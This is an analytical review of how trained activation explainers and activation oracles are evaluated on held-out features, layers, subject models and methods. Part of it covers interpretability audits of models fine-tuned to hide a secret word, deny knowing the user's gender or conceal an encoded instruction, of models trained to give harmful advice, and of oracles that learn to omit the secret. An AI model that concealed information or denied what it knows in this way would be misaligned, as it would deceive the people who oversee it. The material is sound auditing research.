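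Testing on a different dictionary also shows a difference between two adapters that a random split misses. On new Llama Scope features, the Llama Scope adapters with and without a low-rank term scored within two points of each other. On Goodfire features, the one with the low-rank term scored ten points worse, so some of what it learned must have been specific to Llama Scope's features or labels. The scalar adapter's 52.1% is harder to interpret without knowing how many Goodfire features have a close match in Llama Scope.

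The scalar adapter trained on Wikipedia provides the best evidence against copying. Its training data included neither SAE features nor their labels, so it could not have copied a near-duplicate's label or the labelling method's errors. Its hit rate on Llama Scope features was still slightly higher than the existing labels' 36.6%, though lower than the 41.1% those labels achieved with a choice of five paraphrases.

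On detection scoring, however, its F1 on the same features was 0.519, compared with 0.577 for the untrained method and 0.722 for the existing labels. It may have learned to give specific topics, which suit generation scoring better than detection.

The transfer from topics to SAE features didn't work on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The scalar adapter trained on Wikipedia had a hit rate of 17.1%, about the same as the full-rank adapter's 16.5%, and the untrained method did better than both at 28.5%. These figures don't show a clear advantage for the simpler adapter, although Pepper and colleagues say their pattern replicates on Gemma. In the opposite direction, from SAE features to topics, the scalar adapter did better, with a recall@1 of 3.2% against 0.4%.

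### Full activations and differences

Li and colleagues trained their explainers only on SAE features, then tested them on two other kinds of vector: the full activation at a token in ordinary web text, and the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as the ones about Paris and Rome. Neuronpedia has no labels for these vectors, so the explanations have only a simulator score.

| Source of the description | Full activations | Activation differences |
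|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained model, best of five attempts | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Near-duplicates are unlikely to matter here, because a full activation is roughly a sum of many features. The explainer must have learned something that applies beyond single SAE directions. Its higher score on full activations (49.7) doesn't mean that it describes them better than features, because the scores have different ceilings and both baselines also do better on full activations.

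With full activations, an explainer could again use text inversion, recovering the topic of the source text and describing that, and similar texts probably have activations that point in similar directions. This is less useful with activation differences, because subtracting one prompt's activation from another's removes much of what they share. The trained explainer's lead over the untrained model is larger on differences, at 11 points compared with 6.4 on full activations. But an explainer may still score well by naming Paris, whether or not the model uses that part of the difference to choose its answer.

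Pepper and colleagues also tested whether their adapters could read full activations, using two-step questions like the one about *The Republic*. The aim was to find the unstated intermediate answer. The researchers generated 6,400 descriptions per question, ten at each of 32 layers and 20 token positions, and counted a success if any of them named the right entity. The scalar adapter trained on Wikipedia succeeded on 91.0% of 500 questions, the one trained on Llama Scope on 66.4%, and the untrained method on 56.4%.

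With so many attempts, some successes could be lucky guesses, especially for an adapter that tends to name famous people and places. The SAE-trained adapter's failures are more informative. It often named or described the current token instead of the entity, even in later layers. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to its training data, since many SAE labels describe individual tokens. The adapter applied this pattern from its training labels to vectors that the labelling method had never labelled.

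## Held-out layers

Holding out a whole layer may not be a stricter test than holding out a random sample of features. Every vector from the held-out layer is new to the explainer, but a layer keeps most of what it receives from the one before, so its vectors may closely resemble those in the training set.

### How much one layer changes

Each layer adds two outputs to the residual stream. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. If $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are these outputs, the activation becomes

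$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Suppose each layer adds a vector that is 30% as long as the current activation and orthogonal to that activation and all earlier ones. Activations at neighbouring layers would then have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}$, or 0.96, and activations eight layers apart would still have a similarity of 0.71.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) finds that activations at adjacent layers are more similar in larger models, measured over 10 million tokens after subtracting each layer's average activation. The paper also trains a single SAE on the activations of all layers, and this SAE's features are active at more layers in larger models. A held-out layer is therefore probably an easier test when the subject model is large.

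Some features change with depth. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, features in early layers often respond to simple properties of words, such as their first letters, while later ones are more abstract and guide the model's behaviour. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* reports that two earlier features can jointly create a later one even if neither points in a similar direction to it. Such new directions are the most informative test items in a held-out layer, but an average over all the layer's features may mostly reflect directions that the explainer has already seen in nearby layers.

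Because typical features differ between layers, each layer also has its own label prior. An explainer that can identify a vector as coming from layer 1 could predict, from the layer alone, a label about spelling or a particular word.

### Removing the layer number

Li and colleagues include the layer in their questions, as in "What does feature v mean at layer 12?" To test whether their trained explainer needed the layer number, they compared the first ten tokens of its answers to each of 100 test prompts with and without the correct number. Removing the number left 77.3% of the tokens unchanged, and giving a wrong one left 75.2% unchanged.

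The explainer therefore seems to make little use of the stated layer, and probably doesn't rely on it to predict the kind of label. Li and colleagues suggest that SAE features from different layers occupy roughly similar spaces, so the explainer can treat them alike. But it may also identify the layer from the vector, as their explainers can in the patching task, in which case it could treat each layer differently without using the stated number.

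The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Descriptions of unrelated features can share tokens because many begin with phrases such as "references to". But one extra word shifts all later tokens, and a good paraphrase counts as a mismatch. Li and colleagues trained the explainer on several wordings of the question, so they could measure how much its answers change when only the wording does. If about 77% of the tokens also matched in that comparison, removing the layer number would have no effect beyond that of rewording the question.

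Li and colleagues also cite the Llama lookup as support, saying it works better when it searches all layers than when it searches only one. But the February 2026 version of their paper contains only one lookup score for Llama, so the size of the difference is unclear. For Gemma, the two searches were about equal.

Both searches can also return training features from the test feature's own layer. A lookup that excludes that layer would be the right baseline for a held-out layer.

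### Which layers were unseen

Several results that seem to show generalisation across layers come from layers that were in the training data.

| Test | Training layers | Test layers | Unseen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SAE features | 31 of 32 | The same 31 | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues, main tests | 25%, 50% and 75% depth | 50% depth | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues, classification by depth | 25%, 50% and 75% depth | Seven depths from 0% to 75% | 0%, 10%, 33% and 66% depth |
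| Pepper and colleagues, pooled SAE adapter | All 32 | The same 32 | None |
| Pepper and colleagues, Qwen topic adapters | Middle half | The same half | None |
| Pepper and colleagues, two-step questions | Layer 19 | All 32 | 31 |

Pepper and colleagues trained one scalar affine adapter on SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with a separate adapter for each layer. The hit rate was 65.7% for the pooled adapter, 64.7% for the separate adapters, and 41.0% for the untrained method. These rates are higher than in their other experiments because success on any of four attempts counted as a hit. The pooled adapter didn't receive the layer number, so a single scale and bias can serve every layer about as well as separate ones.

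Pepper and colleagues took this as a sign that directions keep their meaning across layers, but they also suggested that the bias may instead work like a general instruction that gets the frozen model to produce good descriptions, whatever the layer. Their full-rank Qwen adapters are better evidence for shared directions, because they can transform each direction differently. A single matrix had to work for the whole middle half of the model (layers 7 to 20 of 28).

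Neither experiment tests an unseen layer, though with the 32 separate adapters such a test would require little compute. Researchers could apply each adapter to the 31 layers it wasn't trained on, which gives 992 combinations, and measure how quickly the hit rate falls with distance from the training layer. Scalar adapters might show little decline because they have so few parameters, so the same experiment with full-rank adapters would be more informative.

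Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on unseen layers, although their main results come from 50% depth. On classification questions, the oracles did well at 33% and 66% depth but much worse at 0% and 10%. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, 33% depth is only three layers after a trained layer, and 66% is about three layers before one. Both also lie between trained depths, while 0% and 10% lie outside the trained range.

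Karvonen and colleagues point out two possible causes of the poor results in early layers. Early activations may contain less of the information needed to answer, or the oracle may be unable to read unfamiliar activations. Training an oracle on the early layers could distinguish these causes. If that oracle also did badly, the information would probably be missing or hard to extract.

An explainer can also do badly at a layer it was trained on. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, such as a word or the user's gender. The oracles did worse with activations from 75% depth than from 50%, although both depths were in the training data. If the researchers had held out the 75% layer, the drop would have looked like a failure to generalise.

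The most useful layer also differs between subject models. For Pepper and colleagues' Qwen adapters, it was 38% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter model and between 63% and 73% of the way through the others. A score on an unseen layer therefore needs to be compared with the score of the same kind of explainer trained on that layer.

### The two-step questions across layers

Pepper and colleagues' two-step questions, such as the one about *The Republic*, test the Wikipedia adapter on unseen layers, because it had trained only on vectors from layer 19. The adapter found the intermediate answer in at least one of the 32 layers for 91.0% of questions, and at its best single layer for 73.0%.

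For comparison, they trained a separate linear probe for each layer to predict a text embedding of the answer. The best probe succeeded on 67.0% of questions, and all 32 together succeeded on 85.6%. An adapter trained at one layer did better than all 32 probes together.

Most of this ability may come from the frozen model, because the untrained method succeeded on more than half of the questions and the adapter adds only a scale and a bias. The result shows that what the adapter learned at layer 19 is useful at other layers, but not that it learned how the layers work.

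Counting successes at early layers is also a problem, because the frozen model receives the inserted vector at its input and processes it through all its layers. Suppose that an activation from layer 2 identifies the book but the subject model hasn't yet worked out the author. The explainer can then work out "Plato" itself, using the same layers that the subject model would have used next. Its answer would name the book's author correctly while misreporting what the subject model had computed by layer 2.

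Pepper and colleagues report that the trained adapter finds the intermediate answer over a broader range of layers than the untrained method. The adapter may read weak signals better, or it may give the frozen model a better starting point for working out the answer.

Comparing layers on the same prompt can help because the text stays the same while the subject model's computation progresses. An explainer that relies on text inversion could name Plato as soon as the activation identifies the book, whereas one that tracks the computation should name him only once the model has represented him. Linear probes offer a rough check on when that happens, since they have much less capacity to work out the author themselves. If the explainer often names Plato several layers before any probe can detect him, it is probably doing some of the reasoning itself. The check isn't conclusive, because the model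 could represent Plato in a form that a linear probe misses.

### Leaving out a block of layers

Holding out a single layer leaves its neighbours on both sides in the training data. Holding out a contiguous block is a better test because the layers in its middle are farther from any layer in the training data.

The table shows how much this could matter in a model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, if a feature has an independent 90% chance of persisting from each layer to the next. The 90% is invented, and real features probably vary a lot.

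| Held-out layers | Layer tested | Distance to trained layers | Features with a copy in a trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 15 | 1 on each side | 99% |
| 12 to 19 | 15 | 4 and 5 | 86% |
| 8 to 23 | 15 | 8 and 9 | 65% |
| 24 to 31 | 31 | 8, on one side only | 43% |

Holding out even a block of eight middle layers leaves most features with a copy in the training layers. Holding out the last eight is stricter, but late layers may have different kinds of features, so the two tests measure slightly different things. It would be best to run both and report the score at each distance from the training layers. Researchers should also separately score the features with no close counterpart in any training layer.

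One comparison is an explainer that treats each vector as if it came from the nearest trained layer:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{near}}(v, \ell) = \mathcal{E}(v, \ell^*), \qquad \ell^* = \arg\min_{k \in L_{\text{train}}} |k - \ell|$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the set of layers the explainer was trained on. If this explainer scores as well as one given the true layer, the result is no evidence that the explainer has learned anything specific to the new layer.

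This substitution is unavoidable for some explainers. When Li and colleagues need a matrix to convert the subject model's vectors, they train a separate one for each layer, so the explainer would have to use another layer's matrix for an unseen layer.

The comparison is most useful when a direction stays the same but the feature's behaviour changes. For example, a direction might be active on every use of "bank" at layer 11 but only on river banks at layer 15. An explainer that receives only the direction must give both features the same description, so it will be wrong about at least one. To get both right, an explainer must also use the layer number. One that ignores the number may generalise easily to new layers, but it will miss any change that isn't visible in the direction.

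The direction that represents a concept can also change between layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* allows for this by applying existing "tuned lens" transformations, which are learned corrections for such shifts, before the activations enter its SAE. Researchers could similarly learn a map from the held-out layer to the nearest layer the explainer was trained on. If the map restored the explainer's score, the earlier failure would have come mainly from the change in directions. The map must not use labels from the held-out layer, because the test is meant to show what the explainer can do without them.

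### Attention and MLP outputs

Researchers can also hold out a component of a layer. They commonly train SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, so they could train an explainer only on residual-stream features and test it on features from the other two.

The outputs of attention and the MLP are vectors in the same space as the residual stream, because the layer adds them to it. If an explainer has learned how a direction affects later layers, some of that knowledge should apply to these outputs too. An MLP feature that adds the direction for "city names" should affect later layers in much the same way as a residual-stream feature with that direction. But the inputs that activate the two features may differ. A residual-stream feature can be active because an earlier layer added the information, while the MLP feature is active only when this layer adds to it.

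In early experiments, Li and colleagues tried explaining features from components other than the residual stream, but the explainers "struggled to reproduce these explanations". A footnote mentions this without scores. They hypothesize that an explainer needs to receive a vector at the same type of location it came from. They insert vectors at the embedding layer, which is part of the residual stream, so residual-stream features fit but others may not.

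This could explain a failure on activations from inside the MLP, which have 14,336 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and don't share the residual stream's directions. It is less convincing for the outputs that the layer adds to the residual stream, unless those vectors look unusual in some other way. They might differ in length, for example, so a fair test should scale all vectors to the same length. Researchers should also train a second explainer on the new component's features. If the second explainer does well and the first doesn't, the vectors contain the information, but what the first explainer learned applies mainly to the residual stream.

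## Held-out subject models

A model that the explainer never trained on should be a demanding test, because all its weights and activations are new. But researchers call very different experiments "cross-model", and in some of them the tested model also supplies training data.

| Arrangement | Training data from the tested subject | Main shortcuts left open |
|---|---|---|
| A different model explains the same subject | Feature labels | All those that held-out features leave open |
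| The subject is a fine-tuned copy of the training model | None | The shared base model, traces of the fine-tuning |
| The subject is from a new family and gets a new adapter | Texts, questions and answers | Text recovery through the adapter |
| The subject is new and the explainer gets no retraining | None | Label style, general knowledge |

### A different explainer for the same subject

Li and colleagues also tested their privileged-access hypothesis (that a model explains itself better than other models can) on SAE features. They trained several explainers on the same labels for Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the same held-out features. Only the explainer changes, so the experiment holds out no subject model.

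The table gives their scores out of 100. The last column shows how similar the explainer's activations are to the subject's on the same text.

| Explainer | Judge score | Simulator score | Full activations | Activation differences | Similarity to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 | Same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 85.3% |
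| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained matrix | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random matrix | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | Not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 | 0.1% |

Being the same model as the subject doesn't seem to help an explainer in itself. Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B and a very similar training history, explains Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explains itself. With Gemma-2-9B as the subject, the instruction-tuned version did better than Gemma-2-9B itself. These results support the weaker claim that closely related models explain a subject better than unrelated models do, rather than the original hypothesis. Li and colleagues conclude that similar activations predict good explanations.

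Their similarity measure, though, compares the two models' vectors number by number, so it is high only if both models use the same coordinates. If someone shuffled the order of the 4,096 numbers in Llama's activations and rearranged its weights to match, the shuffled model would give exactly the same outputs as the original, but its measured similarity to the original would be close to zero. Qwen's 0.1% therefore shows that its coordinates are unrelated to Llama's, but not that it represents different information.

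An explainer whose activations use different coordinates from the subject's has to learn to translate the subject's activations into its own. Li and colleagues train a matrix for each layer to do this, both for Qwen and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They say the matrices are needed because the vectors differ in length, although they list 4,096 dimensions for both Qwen and the subject. For the larger Llama, they compare starting from a random matrix with starting from one already trained to convert the subject's activations on web text into the larger model's activations on the same text.

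The better starting point raised the judge score by 10 points and the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. This is stronger evidence for the role of alignment than the comparison between models, because the explainer is the same. Some of the gain on full activations may arise because the matrix was trained on the same collection of web text that supplied the test activations. But the score on activation differences, which come from other texts, also rose from 12.2 to 20.6.

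Qwen's scores vary most with the kind of vector. It is only six points behind Llama-3.1-8B on the judge score for held-out features, but on full activations it scores 21.1, less than half of Llama's score and below both an untrained Llama and the nearest-label lookup.

This is probably because training on single features only requires the matrix to give each feature a code that Qwen can learn to recognise. A full activation is roughly a sum of many features, and Qwen may be unable to interpret a sum of such codes, whereas for Llama the same sum is an ordinary activation. If this is right, Qwen learned something close to a codebook for feature labels, and testing on held-out features alone would hardly have revealed it.

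Qwen also needs far more labels than Llama. With 0.8% of the training features, its judge score was about 25 points (35% of its final score) and its simulator score about 10 (24%), both lower than the lookup's scores with the same data. A full set of matrices for 31 layers has about 520 million entries, which is a lot to learn from about 32,000 labels. So Llama's advantage with little data may come mostly from not having to learn a translation.

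Every explainer in the table can learn how Neuronpedia words its labels, so label style is unlikely to explain the large gaps on full activations. But the labels and test features are the same as in the random split of features, so near-duplicates and the labelling method's errors can still raise the scores. Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated explainer, scored 34.5 on Gemma's features, only one or two points more than the lookup.

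### Fine-tuned copies of the training model

Karvonen and colleagues do hold out the subject's weights. They train each activation oracle on one model, then use it without further training on fine-tuned copies of that model. They do this in their PersonaQA test and in their audits, which aim to uncover either information that a copy withholds or the topic of its fine-tuning.

Three of the audits use secret-keeping models by Cywiński and colleagues. In Taboo, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. In the gender task, copies of the same model adapt their answers to the user's gender but deny knowing it. In Secret Side Constraint, a copy of Llama-3.3-70B follows but refuses to reveal an instruction written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

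For Taboo, the researchers gave the subject the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", collected its activations, and then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. That method was based on the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into word predictions as if the activation came from the last layer.

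An explainer that always named the same one of the 20 words would be right 5% of the time if every model counted equally. The 4% baseline is no better than this, so the oracle's 21% must depend on the activations. That average could come from occasional success on all 20 models or reliable success on about four.

The score also depends on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts was 4.4% accurate when given activations from the whole sequence and 21.6% accurate when given only those from the token that starts the assistant's turn. That difference is as large as the full oracle's lead over the logit lens. Karvonen and colleagues used the whole sequence for their main results and point out that an auditor who doesn't know the answers would find it hard to choose the best token.

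On Secret Side Constraint, the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% against 52%. The prompt contains this secret encoded in base64, so an oracle could in principle recover the string and decode it. Text inversion is therefore harder to rule out here than in Taboo. The oracle was 97% accurate on the gender task, but that task has only two possible answers.

The oracle matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of the three tasks. The strongest of these methods had the subject continue a sentence such as "The secret is...". Where prompting also works, an audit can succeed without the activations, though the oracle receives the activations rather than the subject's answers.

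The audits of misaligned models instead give the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and the promotion of dangerous sports, which gave six models. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They then gave the oracle the activation differences for the first ten tokens and asked what was happening in the text.

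An AI agent received ten of the oracle's answers and could question both models before guessing what the fine-tuning was about. Its guesses scored about 2 out of 5 on average, similar to its results with a specialised method for activation differences and slightly better than with prompting alone.

A score of 2 on this scale requires naming only the rough topic of the training data, such as medicine or finance. Higher scores require the agent to notice that something is wrong with the model, which was hard here because only one of the six models often misbehaved on unrelated questions. The oracle had to generalise to read activation differences, because it had never trained on them. But naming the topic is much easier than explaining why a model gives bad advice.

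### What fine-tuning leaves behind

In all these audits, the explainer, its training subject and the tested subject come from the same base model. The fine-tuned copy's activation is the original one plus a change:

$$h'_{\ell,t}(x) = h_{\ell,t}(x) + \delta_{\ell,t}(x)$$

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so $h$ and $\delta$ are in coordinates that the oracle can already interpret. If $\delta$ resembles the original model's vector for text about the moon, the oracle can name the moon without learning anything about the new model. Describing the new model is then close to describing a familiar direction in the original one.

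The change $\delta$ may also have little to do with what the model is computing at that moment. Karvonen and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues' (2025) finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences, often strongest in the first few tokens of a text. A model trained only on hints about the moon might have the moon direction in its activations on every text, since nothing in its training penalises this. An oracle that reads the trace would identify the secret even on a prompt about arithmetic, where the secret is irrelevant.

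As a precaution, Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned partly on ordinary conversations, which make up 90% of the data for the Taboo and gender models and 50% for the misaligned ones. A constant push towards the moon would make the model's predictions worse in these conversations, so training should limit the change to prompts where it is useful.

The 50% mixture doesn't seem to have removed the traces. It suppressed most misbehaviour on unrelated questions, but the agent could still often identify the topic, even though the activation differences came from a request for a joke. Some of the agent's success may come from questioning the models. The 90% mixture is a stronger safeguard, but without the same audit on models with less chat data, it is unclear how much it helped.

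For a more direct measurement, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* trains 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Half of the copies saw only Taboo data, and the other half also saw an equal amount of ordinary conversation. On unrelated prompts, linear probes identified a copy's hidden word from its activations with at least 98% accuracy.

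The probes were trained and tested on activations from the same 20 copies, so they may have recognised the individual copies instead of the words. A logit-lens test on the average change from fine-tuning often ranked the secret word low on these unrelated prompts, especially for copies trained to refuse questions about it. Fine-tuning evidently changes the activations on unrelated prompts, but the change may not represent the word itself.

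Reading a trace may be good enough for an auditor, because it still exposes the secret. But it is weaker evidence that the explainer tracks the model's mechanism, and it may not work for behaviour that a model acquired in some other way. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow fine-tuning changes a model in far fewer ways than realistic training does.

Comparing prompts would help separate the possibilities. If the oracle names the secret equally often whether or not the subject is using it, the oracle is probably reading a constant trace. If it succeeds mainly when the subject is working out a hint, it is more likely following the computation.

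### Oracles that fail to name their own concept

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that an oracle does worse on a fine-tuned model if it also trained on that model's activations. The paper trains one oracle on the original Qwen3-8B and others on the fine-tuned copies that hide a word, using the same questions and texts for all of them, and compares how well they identify the secret words.

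The table gives the results for copies that cooperate by giving hints and saw only Taboo data in fine-tuning.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training an oracle on a copy with a different secret lowers accuracy by 23 points, so part of the drop doesn't depend on the secret being the same. Training on a copy with the same secret lowers it by another 36 points. When the copies refuse to discuss their secret, all the oracles do worse and the differences between them are smaller.

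The failure depends on the word rather than on which model is tested. When a single copy hides both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the leaf copy gives "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on the moon copy does the reverse.

The paper argues that the failing oracles still represent the word internally. On hint prompts, a linear probe on layer 33 identifies the hidden word with 93.0% accuracy in the leaf oracle and 94.3% in the original oracle, compared with 20% for chance. But when the logit lens converts the same layer into word predictions, the median rank of "leaf" for the leaf copy falls from 3 in the original oracle to 8,788 in the leaf oracle. The other four words fall from rank 1 or 2 to between 97 and 267.

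The probe result is weaker than it looks, because each probe averages over the tokens of the oracle's written answer. If the leaf oracle usually answers "tree" for the leaf copy, the probe can identify that copy from the word "tree".

The results at early layers support this concern. According to the paper's appendix, the oracle receives the subject's activations at layer 18, so layer 4 could reflect the subject only indirectly, mainly through the words the oracle has already written. Yet the probes on layer 4 are about 98% accurate on hint prompts. A better test would probe the oracle just before it writes its guess and use copies that supplied no training data for the probe.

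Even if the word is present inside the oracle, the oracle could fail to say it for at least two reasons. The simplest is that it inherited the taboo. The paper's main text describes each oracle as a fine-tuned copy of its subject, so the leaf oracle would have started from a model trained never to say "leaf". But the appendix describes the oracles as fine-tuned versions of the original Qwen3-8B, in which case the leaf oracle was never trained against the word.

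The other explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore a constant signal. If the leaf copy's activations contain a leaf direction regardless of the text, that direction doesn't help answer the training questions, which are about the text. An oracle that mentioned leaves would be marked wrong, so training would teach it to ignore the direction. This would explain why the failure is specific to one word and why it persists when the subject hides two words.

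The paper's ablations somewhat favour this second explanation. The researchers removed the oracle's fine-tuning from one range of layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23, where the oracle would first process the subject's activations, restored the word's probability the most, while removing it from the early layers didn't help. If the researchers removed only what the oracle had learned from its own training, an inherited taboo should have remained. But if they also removed the Taboo fine-tuning, the result fits both explanations.

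To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask the leaf oracle an ordinary question, such as what grows on the twigs of a tree, without giving it any activations. An oracle that inherited the taboo should avoid the word "leaf" even then, while one that learned to ignore a direction in its input should answer normally.

If the second explanation is right, the oracle has learned an omission from its training method. The answer key covers only the text, so the oracle learns to leave the secret out. A test on further questions about the text would reward that omission. In that case, researchers also can't assume that an oracle reads the model it was trained on at least as well as it reads an unfamiliar one.

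In the paper, failing oracles often confidently put most of the probability on another word, so the failures aren't obvious from the oracles' confidence. All of these results come from five words and one base model, so we don't yet know how common such failures are.

### New families with a new adapter

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* applies one explainer to subjects from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families. An adapter converts each activation into a series of vectors that the explainer's language model reads as if they were words. To test transfer, the paper takes an explainer trained on one subject, freezes its language model, and trains only a new adapter for another subject.

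The table compares this with training both parts for the new subject. Qwen3-4B is the explainer's language model throughout. The numbers are BERTScores, which use a language model's embeddings to measure how close an answer is in meaning to the reference.

| Subject | What trains on the subject | Classification | Facts | Summaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Adapter and language model | 0.315 | 0.374 | 0.323 | 0.344 |
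| Qwen3-4B | Adapter only | 0.323 | 0.372 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter and language model | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter only | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 |

The best result, 0.347 against 0.344, comes from an explainer whose language model was trained on Llama's activations before reading Qwen's. But that language model is Qwen3-4B, so the explainer and the new subject share a base model. When the new subject is Llama, they don't share one, and the overall score falls from 0.369 to 0.346. Two earlier methods that train Llama to explain itself score higher, at 0.362 and 0.370.

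The adapter trains on the new subject's activations, so the subject isn't held out in the usual sense. In the paper's default design, the adapter has 241 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the trained part of the language model (132 million). The language model's ability to answer questions from an adapter's output transfers to the new subject, but the adapter itself is trained from scratch.

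The method also trains the explainer to recover text. In the first stage, the adapter learns to turn the activation at one token into something the frozen language model can use to reconstruct the text up to that token. The second stage trains it to answer questions about the same kind of text, such as what the gist is or what a person's profession is. Skipping the first stage lowers the scores, so practice at recovering text helps the explainer answer questions.

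A high score in a new family is therefore good evidence that an adapter can extract a text's content from that family's activations. It is weak evidence of how the subject processes the text, because two models that work quite differently may both encode that content in their activations.

However, the explainer doesn't simply read a full transcript. A version trained only on classification and summaries scored 0.143 on factual questions, and further training on such questions raised the score to 0.366. If the adapter had passed on the text in a readable form, the language model should have been able to answer many of them before that training. Part of the gap probably comes from the form of the answers, since BERTScore also penalises correct answers that are much longer than the reference.

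The explainer's size also matters. On the same Llama activations, with both parts trained, the overall score rises from 0.323 with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to 0.388 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model may make better use of a vague signal or fill more gaps from general knowledge, and these scores don't show which. But in the experiments of Li and colleagues, the much larger Llama was no better than the small one. Size may help only after the explainer has learned to read the subject's coordinates.

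### New subjects without retraining

The strictest test would give an explainer activations from an unfamiliar model without training any component on that model's labels. None of the experiments above does this with an unrelated model. Li and colleagues test only on the subject model that supplied the labels, Karvonen and colleagues test only on fine-tuned copies, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains an adapter for every subject model.

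An explainer would probably fail the test on an unrelated subject model. Qwen's and Llama's coordinates have almost nothing in common, so an explainer trained on one would receive meaningless vectors from the other. A low score would show that the explainer can't read the coordinates, but not whether it had learned anything about mechanisms.

Researchers could learn a translation without using any labels, in the way that Li and colleagues pre-trained a matrix for the larger Llama. They run both models on the same texts and choose the matrix that brings the subject's activations closest to the explainer's:

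$$\Pi_\ell^* = \arg\min_{\Pi_\ell}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}\big\|_2$$

Here $h^{\mathcal{M}}$ comes from the subject model and $h^{\mathcal{E}}$ from the explainer's own base model. Li and colleagues then trained their matrix on feature labels, but a researcher could instead freeze it and test the explainer directly.

This would introduce another shortcut. The matrix learns to predict what the explainer's base model would have computed on the same text, so it tends to drop whatever is peculiar to the subject. The explainer could then describe its own representation of the text and be right whenever the two models agree. To show that it had used information from the subject, it would have to be right on texts that the models represent differently, for example because they have learned different facts about the same person.

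The test would be simpler with closely related models. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have nearly the same coordinates, so an explainer trained on one could read the other without any matrix. Most of its answers would be right just because the models are so alike, and the informative items would again be those about features that behave differently in the two models.

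## Held-out explanation methods and independent answer keys

An explainer that only copies T, the explanation method that produced its training labels, can score well on new inputs, features, layers and subject models if T also produces the test answers. To hold out the method, researchers still train the explainer on T's labels but score it against a second method, T′, or against the subject model's own behaviour. Copying T's mistakes then no longer counts as correct, unless T′ makes the same mistakes.

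### When two methods share their errors

Suppose that, on items where T is wrong, T′ repeats T's wrong answer with probability $\rho$ and otherwise gives the right one. A perfect imitator matches T′ on a share $\rho$ of these items, and a perfect tracker matches it on the rest. Each match on such an item therefore has a likelihood ratio in favour of tracking of

$$\Lambda = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

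If T′ repeats one in ten of T's errors, the ratio is 9. If it repeats half of them, the ratio is 1 and a match is no evidence either way. If it repeats nine in ten, a match favours imitation by 9 to 1.

The rate at which T and T′ agree doesn't determine $\rho$. If T is wrong on 20 of 100 items, and T′ repeats 18 of those errors and gets everything else right, the two agree on 98 items. Two methods that each make one mistake, on different items, also agree on 98. Telling these cases apart requires facts from a source that neither method uses.

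Labelling methods are likely to share errors. Two pipelines that choose excerpts the same way can miss the same things, even if different companies run them.

An intervention on the subject model is a more independent check. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as their standard. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph, which maps how internal features contribute to one another, showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph came from a replacement network built to imitate Claude, so it could have been wrong about Claude. The intervention tested the graph on Claude itself, where effects predicted from a wrong graph would tend not to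 appear.

The evidence on how often interpretability methods disagree is indirect. Karvonen and colleagues generated labels for 20,000 features from each of three SAEs for Qwen3-8B and used detection scoring to test them against the features' true activations. About 15,000 labels per SAE scored above 80%, a moderately strict threshold, so roughly a quarter failed.

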